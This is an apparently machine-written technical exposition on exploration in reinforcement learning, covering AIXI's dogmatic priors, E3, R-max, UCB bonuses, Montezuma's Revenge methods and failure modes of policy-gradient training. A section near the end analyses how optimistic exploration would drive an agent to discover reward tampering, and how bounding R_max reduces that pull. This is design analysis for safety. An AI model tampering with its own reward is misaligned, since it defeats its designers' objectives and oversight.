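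The theorem applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. The lemma holds because such an agent can never rule out that its next attempt will suddenly make much higher rewards available. A designer who needs success only in a narrower class of environments, where no such change occurs, can require less exploration. For example, the theorem does not apply to a tabular Q-learner, because its guarantees cover only finite Markov environments. The learner can still get trapped in a state like the basement.

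Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations in a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 runs, three agents designed for asymptotic optimality explored until they fell into traps. An agent that let a mentor choose its exploratory moves did better, and handed over only about 7% of its steps. However, the mentor knew where the traps were, while the other agents could learn this only by falling in, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well each agent would explore with the same information.

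### When a rational learner stops experimenting

Economists asked instead how much a learner would want to explore. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how many customers would buy at each price. As *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains, this is often the same problem as a two-armed bandit, the choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Rothschild showed that a seller who maximises expected discounted profit may stop experimenting and charge the worse price forever.

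For example, a seller can charge an old price, which brings a profit of 0.5 from every customer, or a new price, which brings a profit of 1 from each customer who buys. The seller thinks it equally likely that 60% of customers would buy at the new price and that nobody would. Profit from each customer counts 0.9 times as much as profit from the one before.

Keeping the old price forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the seller tries the new price on one customer, the probability of a sale is 0.3. A sale would prove that the new price is the better one, and using it from then on would be worth 6. Without a sale, the seller can go back to the old price. The trial is therefore worth

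$$0.3 + 0.9\,(0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 5) = 5.07$$

which is slightly better than 5, so the seller tries it.

If the customer walks away, the probability that the new price is better falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and by the same calculation a second trial is worth 4.83. Even a second trial that was certain to show which price is better would be worth only 4.93. The seller therefore returns to the old price and has no reason ever to reconsider, since sales at the old price give no information about the new one. If the new price is better, the seller abandons it in this way with probability 0.4.

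Patience reduces the risk but does not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller gives up only after three failures in a row, and abandons a better price with probability 6.4%. With 0.999 it takes six failures, and the probability is 0.4%. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) analysed a much wider range of problems with discounting. They found that the learner's beliefs settle down under general conditions, but that the best strategy leads them to the truth only in some problems.

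A seller on a GLIE schedule would find the better price with probability one, but would also keep testing the new price forever even if nobody wanted to buy at it. Infinite exploration is a condition for guaranteeing that behaviour eventually becomes optimal. A learner that maximises discounted reward need not explore forever, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

### Priors that prevent exploration

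The seller can decide badly if its beliefs are wrong. Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent, in 2000. It starts with a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. This was false, as Orseau showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and it is also false for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

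Cohen and colleagues give a simple example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming, and considers early steps more likely than late ones. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent instead first tries it at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries it again and won't find out if the rewards begin at step 200.

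A bad prior can stop exploration from the start. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy, however poor. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever after the first deviation. In one version, this environment has a weight of 91% and ordinary environments share the other 9%, so deviating is worth at most 0.09, even if it brings the maximum reward in every ordinary environment. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so.

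Experience never corrects the prior, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. A tabular learner's estimate for an action it never tries stays frozen for the same reason. A dogmatic prior is contrived, and the result does not mean that a typical prior behaves this way, but it does rule out any guarantee for AIXI that holds for every prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to more classes of environments.

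The usual remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. With the dogmatic prior above, about 9% of the draws would be environments without the threatened punishment, so the agent would sooner or later deviate. A single positive reward afterwards would show that the threat was empty. If the threat is real, though, the agent will earn nothing for the rest of its existence. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem on destruction and incapacitation applies to the agent again. Cohen and colleagues think it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great.

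## Steering exploration towards untried actions

In an environment without traps, exploring everything is safe, but it may take far too long. The theorems on infinite visitation put no limit on the time an agent needs, and an agent that relies on random moves can need an enormous number of them. Faster methods record how often the agent has tried each action and steer it towards those it has rarely tried.

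### Why random exploration is too slow

Suppose a robot must cross a chain of $H$ cells. Each cell has two buttons, one that moves the robot forward a cell and one that sends it back to the first cell. The buttons' positions vary from cell to cell. The only reward is 1 for pressing the forward button in the last cell, after which the robot starts again. Langford compares this structure to a key lock in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

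A robot that tosses a coin in each cell gets through all $H$ cells with probability $1/2^H$ per attempt, so it needs $2^H$ attempts on average. For 20 cells that is about a million attempts. For 50 cells it is about $10^{15}$, which would take about 36 years at a million attempts per second. With ten buttons per cell instead of two, 20 cells would take $10^{20}$ attempts on average.

Choosing a different update rule does not help. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that, in a similar chain, Q-learning and SARSA tables that start at 0 stay there until the first success. Until then, the greedy action is no better than a guess.

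ε-greedy exploration can even do worse than choosing actions at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the chain problem in which each step towards the goal carries a small penalty. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned about the penalty, it prefers to turn back. With ε = 0.1 it then moves forward only 5% of the time, so it would get through a chain of 20 cells about once in $10^{26}$ attempts.

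The coin-tossing robot tries both buttons in every cell infinitely often with probability one, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to it. This is true even with 50 cells, but the guarantee has no practical value at that size.

### Optimistic starting values

The usual remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent treats an untried action as good until experience shows otherwise. The simplest way is to start every entry in the table at a value higher than any action could be worth.

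Suppose the robot uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.9$, overwrites entries with each new result, and always takes the greedy action. Each return to the first cell ends an episode, and all entries start at 2. If the robot presses the back button in some cell, the button's entry for that cell falls to 0 and the robot never presses it there again. If it presses the forward button first, the forward entry falls to at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The back button's entry is still 2, so the robot presses it on its next visit and learns that it is worth 0.

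The robot therefore presses each back button exactly once. In a chain of 20 cells, it fails in 20 episodes and succeeds in all the others, so its first success comes by the 21st episode. With 50 cells, the first success comes by the 51st.

This works because the updates spread optimism backwards. The high values of untried buttons in one cell raise the estimated value of the forward button in the previous cell. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent takes several uninformative steps to reach a place where it can learn something. They contrast it with exploration that values only the information from the next action. Once an agent exploring that way has learned what both buttons in the first cell do, pressing them again gives it no new information, so it has no incentive to move forward.

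Optimistic starting values are less reliable when rewards are random, because their influence can fade before the agent has enough data. In the earlier two-action example, A always gives a reward of 1 and B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.2. Suppose both estimates start at 10 and the step sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If B's first nine rewards are all 0, its estimate falls to 1, while A's stays above 1 forever. The greedy learner then never tries B again. The probability of nine zeros in a row is 13%.

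### E3: explore or exploit

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave the first algorithm with a proven limit on the time an agent needs to achieve near-optimal performance in a general finite MDP. In this algorithm, called E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), the agent builds a model of the environment by recording where each action leads and the reward in each state.

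In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action in it a fixed number of times. In a known state, the agent does two calculations on its model, which represents all unknown states as a single extra state. The first finds the policy with the highest return within the known states, and the second finds the policy most likely to reach an unknown state within $T$ steps, where $T$ is the planning horizon. The agent follows the first policy if it is good enough and the second otherwise.

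The proof rests on a lemma that at least one of the two policies is always useful. Let $G$ be the largest possible return over $T$ steps. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, one of the following holds:

- Some policy that stays among the known states has a return within $\alpha$ of the best possible.
- Some policy reaches an unknown state within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/G$.

The return of the best policy for the whole environment is the sum of two parts, one from runs that stay among known states and one from runs that leave them. If the first part is more than $\alpha$ short of the total, the second is at least $\alpha$. No run has a return above $G$, so the probability of leaving the known states is at least $\alpha/G$. With $G = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each attempt to explore has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state. There are finitely many states and each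 needs a fixed number of visits to become known, so the agent cannot keep exploring for long.

Kearns and Singh prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy. They stress that the agent may never complete its model, because it can stop as soon as the known part contains a good enough policy. They concede that their bounds are far too large to show that the algorithm is practical.

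### R-max on the chain

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, simplified the idea by making the choice between exploring and exploiting implicit. Their agent needs to know the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state pays $R_{\max}$ and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever. It marks every state-action pair as unknown.
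2. It computes the policy that earns the most over the next $T$ steps in this model, and follows it.
3. After each action, it records the next state. If this was its first try of the pair, it also enters the observed reward in the model.
4. When it has tried a pair $K$ times, it marks the pair as known and replaces the move to the imaginary state with the observed frequencies.
5. It then computes a new policy and continues.

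The agent always follows the best policy for its model. It needs no separate decision to explore, because the model assigns high values to unknown state-action pairs. If the agent reaches an unknown pair, it learns something. If it doesn't, it has visited only pairs that the model describes accurately, so its return is close to the model's prediction. That prediction is at least as high as the true optimum, because the model's only errors are overestimates.

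Nothing in the chain is random, so one try per pair is enough and we can set $K = 1$. With 20 cells and a horizon of 40 steps, R-max has tried all 40 pairs after exactly 230 steps. The table shows how often R-max has pressed each button at that point and after another million attempts.

| Button | Presses after 230 steps | Presses after another million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Back, in any one cell | 1 | 1 |
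| Forward, cell 1 | 20 | 1,000,020 |
| Forward, cell 10 | 11 | 1,000,011 |
| Forward, cell 20 | 1 | 1,000,001 |

For 50 cells, the total is 1,325 steps. With $K = 10$, both totals are about ten times as large, but still tiny compared with $10^{15}$ attempts.

The value of $K$ that the proof requires is another matter. It is at least

$$\left(\frac{4\,N\,T\,R_{\max}}{\epsilon}\right)^3$$

where $N$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error in average reward per step. An optimal robot in the 20-cell chain earns 0.05 per step, so a useful tolerance might be 0.01. Even with a horizon of only 20 steps, $K$ would then be about $4 \times 10^{15}$, far more than the million attempts that coin-tossing needs. A polynomial bound is guaranteed to beat an exponential one only when the problem is large enough. In practice, a designer picks a much smaller $K$ and gives up the formal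 guarantee.

R-max can also leave an action untried forever. Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$ and the agent earns 0.98 per step from a routine it knows well. To reach an untried action, it must take one step that gives no reward. Over a horizon of 40 steps, the routine earns 39.2, while going to try the action earns at most 39 even in the optimistic model, so the agent never tries it.

### Confidence bonuses

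R-max treats a pair as completely unknown until its $K$th try and as known afterwards. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods reduce the optimism gradually. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among $A$ actions and no states change, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{L}{2\,n_a}}, \qquad L = \ln(2AT^2)$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried $a$, and $T$ is the planned number of rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent tries every action once before using the formula. The second term is the exploration bonus, which halves when $n_a$ quadruples.

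*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the formula. With probability at least $1 - 1/T$, every average stays within its bonus of the true mean throughout the run. The best action's score is then at least its true mean. The chosen action's score is at least as high as the best action's, and its true mean is at most two bonuses below its score. Each choice therefore loses at most twice the chosen action's bonus.

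In an earlier example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 1 with probability 0.6, so each choice of the safe action loses 0.1 on average. In a run of a million rounds, $L$ is about 29. After the agent has tried the safe action roughly 5,800 times, twice its bonus is below 0.1, and the agent stops choosing it. In general, the regret of UCB grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while that of ε-greedy exploration grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds give a regret of 1,000 for UCB and 10,000 for ε-greedy.

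With a fixed $L$, the agent can stop trying an action for good. A common alternative replaces the planned number of rounds with the current round $t$ and uses the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_a}$. The bonus of a neglected action then grows without limit, so the agent always tries it again eventually, which satisfies infinite exploration. This version is still not strictly GLIE, because the agent never stops making non-greedy choices, although they become ever rarer.

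Jin and colleagues added such a bonus to Q-learning. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, and keep a separate table for each step of the episode. All entries start at $H$, the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, and on the $t$-th try of a pair the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_t\bigl(r + V(s') + b_t\bigr)$$

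$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad b_t = c\,\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,\iota}{t}}$$

where $V(s')$ is the highest entry for the next state, capped at $H$, $c$ is a constant, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the problem and the length of the run. Because the bonus is part of the target, it passes from later steps of the episode to earlier ones, which makes the exploration deep.

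The step size matters as much as the bonus. With the usual $1/t$, an entry is a plain average of all past targets, including early ones that reflected only optimism about later steps. With Jin and colleagues' step size and $H = 20$, the hundredth target gets a weight of 0.175 instead of 0.01, so the entry depends mainly on recent targets. They say this choice is essential to keep the number of samples needed from growing exponentially with $H$.

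They prove that, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the method finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal in about $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ steps. A more complicated bonus reduces this number by a factor of $H$ once the run is long enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the simpler bonus is about $5 \times 10^8$ steps for the 20-cell chain with $\epsilon = 0.5$, while coin-tossing reaches its first reward there after about two million steps on average. For 50 cells, the bound is about $10^{11}$ steps, while coin-tossing takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps on average to reach its first reward.

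In *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved a sample complexity bound of about $SA/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^7)$ for continuing tasks with discounting. The dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$ is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^7$ is ten million.

Thompson sampling, described in the previous section, can also explore deeply. In the example of Osband and colleagues, a chest at the end of a chain is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. An optimistic agent assumes treasure and finds out within $N$ episodes, where $N$ is the length of the chain. An agent using Thompson sampling assumes treasure in about half of the episodes, so it needs at most $2N$ episodes in expectation. An agent that simply maximises expected reward never walks to the chest, because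 the chest is worth nothing on average and the walk carries a negative reward.

### Finite guarantees in place of infinite visits

These methods do not need infinite visitation, because they promise something different:

| Method | Tries of each action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Infinitely many | Estimates converge to $Q^*$, with no time limit |
| SARSA with a GLIE policy | Infinitely many, with exploration fading out | Estimates and behaviour become optimal, with no time limit |
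| E3 and R-max | Finitely many may be enough | Return close to optimal after a polynomial number of steps, with a chosen probability |
| Q-learning with the bonus of Jin and colleagues | Finitely many may be enough | Total regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over a planned run, with a chosen probability |

An earlier section showed that no fixed number of tries is enough in every environment. E3 and R-max do not contradict this, because they allow a small error and a small probability of failure, and they require limits on the rewards to be set in advance. In E3, the number of tries before a state counts as known is proportional to the largest variance of the rewards. If B in the two-action example instead gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.002, the variance of its rewards rises from 16 to 1,996, and the agent needs about 125 times as many tries. If the designer sets the limit too low, the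 guarantee no longer holds.

The finite guarantees are also weaker on the accuracy of the estimates. R-max can behave almost optimally while its model is wrong about every state-action pair it still marks as unknown. Someone who inspects such an agent should check that an action's count has reached the threshold before trusting its estimate.

These guarantees also don't protect the agent from irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can get from any state to any other. For discounted tasks, E3 guarantees a near-optimal policy only from the state where the agent ends up, which it may have reached through a bad early move.

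### Bonuses when states cannot be counted

A count is useless if the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, as in a video game where each state is an image. The standard test has been *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) likens the game to a chain in which any wrong action ends the episode. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, scored 0 on it, while an average human scores about 4,750.

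In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to estimate how probable each image is, given the images seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model has trained on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, they would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ for some count $N$ out of $n$ images. Solving for $N$ gives

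$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

An image seen once in 100 frames has $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho' = 2/101$, so the formula returns 1, which is the true count. A new image that resembles familiar ones gets a fairly high pseudo-count, so the agent does not treat every small change as new. The bonus shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes an exploration bonus without a probability model. One neural network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for the images the agent sees. Its error is small for familiar kinds of images and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

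Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, changes where exploration starts. The program keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, selects one, returns to it and explores from there. The original version returned by restoring a saved state of the game, a form of exploring starts. A later version trains a policy to find the way back. For the scores below, after exploring, the program trained a neural network to reproduce the best routes even when the game randomly repeated some of its actions.

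| Method | Year | Average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with ε-greedy exploration | 2015 | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | about 3,500 |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | about 8,150 |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | about 43,800 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen game information | 2021 | about 1.7 million |

These scores do not rank the bonuses alone, because the amount of training differed greatly and only Go-Explore could restore saved states.

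None of these methods has R-max's guarantee. Osband and colleagues object that pseudo-counts work well only if the images the model treats as similar are also similar for the task. If two rooms look almost alike and only one contains a key, visiting the empty room reduces the bonus for visiting the other.

The best-known failure is the "noisy TV". An agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image can earn it forever by watching a screen of random pictures. Burda and colleagues tested this in a 2018 study of curiosity by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

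A bonus based on true counts gradually stops drawing the agent to a screen of random pictures if the number of pictures is limited. With 30 pictures, each has appeared about 100 times after 3,000 views, so a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a picture seen $N$ times has fallen to a tenth of its original size. The error in predicting the next picture stays high, because that picture is chosen at random. Random network distillation avoids this source of error, since its target depends only on the picture already on the screen. But a screen that keeps producing new kinds of pictures can still attract the agent.

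Later work has mostly combined these ideas. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) uses random network distillation and a second bonus for novelty within an episode. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Intelligent Go-Explore, published at a conference in 2025, uses a language model to pick the archived situations that look most promising. Murphy's overview from December 2025 covers exploration bonuses, random network distillation, Go-Explore, and methods in which a language model sets the agent's goals. Researchers have also adapted novelty bonuses to train language models themselves.

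### What a bonus does for unwanted actions

A novelty bonus rewards harmful discoveries as well as useful ones. In the earlier example of the landing and the basement, a robot whose random exploration fades quickly may never jump. An R-max agent with $R_{\max} = 1$ and a horizon of more than two steps is certain to jump, because its model assigns a reward of 1 per step to the untried action and only 0.5 to staying.

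The effect is even larger for actions that take many steps to reach. Suppose that, as in the chain, an agent can tamper with its reward only by taking 20 particular actions in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that chose its actions by coin toss would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts, and one that slightly preferred its usual task would complete it far less often. R-max with one try per state-action pair would complete it within 21 attempts if nothing else in the environment were untried. Random exploration therefore offers some protection against tampering because it is slow, and a good exploration method removes that protection.

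Burda and colleagues saw a harmless version of this attraction in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They explain that surviving near danger is hard, so these situations stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

A bonus can draw the agent only to differences that its counts or network can represent. In the diamonds-and-rocks grid from the first section, one tile changes the reward for collecting a rock from −1 to +1. If the agent's state description includes the tile's setting, collecting a rock after the switch is a new state-action pair, so R-max will seek it out, find the +1 reward and plan to use it again. If the description omits the setting, the pair is the same as before. R-max records a pair's reward in its model only on the first try, so an agent that has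 already received −1 for that rock would not register the change, while a learner that updates its estimates after every try would.

The designer can also weaken the agent's incentive to seek out distant untried actions, including tampering, by setting $R_{\max}$ just above the highest reward the intended task can give. An agent whose known routine already earns close to $R_{\max}$ has little reason to try anything else, as in the example with 0.98 per step. The agent still has an incentive to try untried actions in its current state, and this setting gives no protection once the agent has tried tampering and recorded a higher reward. Pessimistic agents, which assume that untried actions are bad, have no such incentive to try either nearby or distant ones, but they may also miss better ways of doing the task.

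## Exploration when the policy itself is trained by gradient

The bonuses and Q-tables in the earlier sections rely on estimates of what each action is worth. Most current systems, including language models, choose their actions without such a table. They store the policy itself and train it with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's probabilities after each reward in the direction that raises the expected reward. There is usually no ε, so how often the agent tries an action depends on how earlier updates have changed that action's probability.

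### The REINFORCE update

The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In a task with a single choice, the learner stores a number $\theta(a)$, called a preference, for each action. It picks actions with the softmax probabilities

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

The formula resembles Boltzmann exploration, but the preferences are not estimates of reward. After choosing action $a$ and receiving reward $R$, the learner changes the preference of every action $b$:

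$$\theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) + \eta\,R\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(b)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. A positive reward raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers all the others. In a task with several steps, each state has its own preferences, and the discounted sum of later rewards replaces $R$.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.7 and C gives 0. All preferences start at 0, and $\eta = 1$. If the learner chooses B first, B's probability rises from 33% to 50%. A's probability falls to 25%, although A is better and the learner has never tried it.

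Averaged over the learner's random choice of action, the preference for $a$ changes by $\eta\,\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $r(a)$ is the action's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The preference for a better-than-average action therefore rises on average, but very slowly if the action has a tiny probability.

Every action has a positive probability because exponentials are positive. But the agent may still try an action only finitely often if the action's probability shrinks so fast that its sum over time is finite (the summability criterion from the section on schedules).

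### Convergence with exact gradients

If the learner knew all the rewards and transition probabilities, it could apply the average change directly, and every action would contribute to every update without any effect of chance. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that such updates converge to an optimal policy in a finite MDP with separate preferences for each state. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the theorem with a constant learning rate of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, which is 0.000125 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The theorem also requires a positive probability of starting in every state, much like exploring starts.

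The speed of learning is also known for a single choice. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) quote a bound of $5K^2/t$ on the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates, for $K$ actions with equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.4$. With three actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 4,500 updates. Learning can take exponentially longer when there are many states.

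Agarwal and colleagues show how slow gradient training can be with a chain of $H+2$ states that has four actions in most states and a reward only at the end. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the correct action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 100$ this is about $10^{-12}$, so a very poor policy looks almost like an optimum. Sampled updates are no better, because REINFORCE learns nothing until it first reaches the reward, like Q-learning and SARSA in the previous section's chain.

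### How early luck starves the best action

The natural policy gradient speeds up exact updates by dividing each action's update by its probability, so that rare actions move as fast as common ones. With exact rewards, the shortfall then shrinks exponentially. A learner that relies on samples can adjust only the action it chose:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \frac{\eta\,R}{\pi(a)}$$

In the three-action example, suppose the learner chooses B several times in a row. The table shows the probability of A under the two updates, with $\eta = 1$.

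| Choices of B in a row | Probability of A, REINFORCE | Probability of A, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.017% |
| 100 | 0.5% | about $10^{-31}$ |

Under the natural gradient, each choice of B raises B's preference by at least 0.7, so the probability of choosing A falls exponentially and has a finite sum. Choosing C leaves the preferences unchanged because its reward is zero. Multiplying the probabilities along the run gives a 40% chance that the learner never tries A.

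Under REINFORCE, the probability of A after $n$ choices of B is about $0.48/n$, and the sum of these probabilities over $n$ is infinite. The update contains the factor $1 - \pi(B)$, so it shrinks as $\pi(B)$ approaches 1. The chance that the learner has not tried A is about 1% after a thousand choices and keeps falling towards zero.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues call this self-reinforcing behaviour committal in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). They ran a natural-gradient learner on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, adding 1 to every reward. They tested three learning rates with 100 runs each, and the share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that when all rewards are positive and free of noise, a sampled natural-gradient learner has a positive probability of settling on any action, even the worst.

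They also found that if an algorithm has no outside information about which action is best, it can converge to the best action with probability one only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/t$. A faster algorithm must fail to converge to the best action in some runs. One remedy is to train several learners independently and keep the best. If each run failed with probability 0.4, all five out of five would fail about 1% of the time.

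According to the same paper, the natural gradient is the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training methods. These methods limit how far the policy can move in an update, so the failure probabilities in the example do not apply to them.

### Baselines

A baseline is a number that the learner subtracts from each reward before updating. Designers usually add one to reduce noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged if it doesn't depend on the chosen action. But it also affects how the learner commits to an action. With a baseline of 0.85 in the three-action example, choosing B gives −0.15 and lowers B's preference, while choosing A gives +0.15 and raises A's, so either choice shifts the policy towards A over B.

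A designer rarely knows the rewards well enough to choose a number between the best and second-best. Chung and colleagues tested other baselines on the same three rewards, starting with only a 0.6% probability of choosing A. Some natural-gradient runs still settled on B with the baseline that made the gradient estimates least noisy. All 15 runs reached A when the baseline was the policy's current expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline restores convergence for the sampled natural gradient, but the learner would have to know its expected reward exactly.

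A baseline can also slow learning. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations with ten actions in which the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%. REINFORCE did worse when it subtracted the average of past rewards as a baseline. Most of those rewards came from a mediocre action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and each rare try of the best action brought only a small gain.

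### Which actions REINFORCE keeps trying

The main result of that 2023 paper is that REINFORCE converges to the best action with probability one in single-choice tasks, if the learning rate is constant and small enough. In the abstract, the researchers also say that the learner tries every action infinitely often, but their convergence theorem shows only that the probability of choosing the best action tends to 1.

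A follow-up, *Small steps no more* (2025), removes the limit on the learning rate. It also proves a more precise result about exploration, that the learner tries at least two actions infinitely often, including the best one. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward.

Suppose first that the learner tried only one action infinitely often. Then the probabilities of each other action, summed over time, would be finite. The total updates to each preference would also be finite, so every preference would stay bounded. But then every action's probability would stay above a fixed positive number, and the learner would try every action infinitely often, contradicting the assumption.

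Suppose the learner tried the best action only finitely often. Its preference would stay above some lower bound. Among the actions tried infinitely often, the worst one would eventually yield less reward than the policy's average, so its preference would stay below some upper bound. The worst action's probability would then be at most a constant times the best action's. This is impossible, because the best action's probabilities have a finite sum, while the worst action's sum to infinity.

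REINFORCE is therefore proven to become greedy in the limit and to behave optimally in these tasks, but the theorem does not show whether it tries a third or fourth action infinitely often. The result does not extend to tasks with many states, where the learner may also have to reach a state in which the best action is available.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to single-choice policies that compute preferences from features, provided the features meet certain conditions.

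### How the learning rate affects failures

Although training converges at every constant learning rate, not every rate is practical. *Small steps no more* reports simulations with four actions, ten runs per learning rate and a million steps per run. With learning rates of 1 and 10, all runs converged quickly. At the end, one run with a rate of 100 and three runs with a rate of 1,000 were still stuck near a worse action.

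In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied two actions that each give a reward of +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. They counted a run as failed if the learner lost more reward than it would have by choosing between the actions with a coin toss. The table shows the share of failures among 10,000 runs.

| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 steps | Failed after 20,000 steps |
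|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

A few early rewards of −1 make the better action rare, so the learner gets few chances to correct its mistake. Most of these unlucky runs recover at low learning rates, but most remain stuck at a rate of 0.5. Baudry and colleagues proved that, for two actions, regret grows logarithmically if the learning rate is slightly below the gap between the average rewards. If the rate is above the gap, regret can grow as a power of the number of steps. The designer therefore needs a lower bound on the gap, which is often unknown before training.

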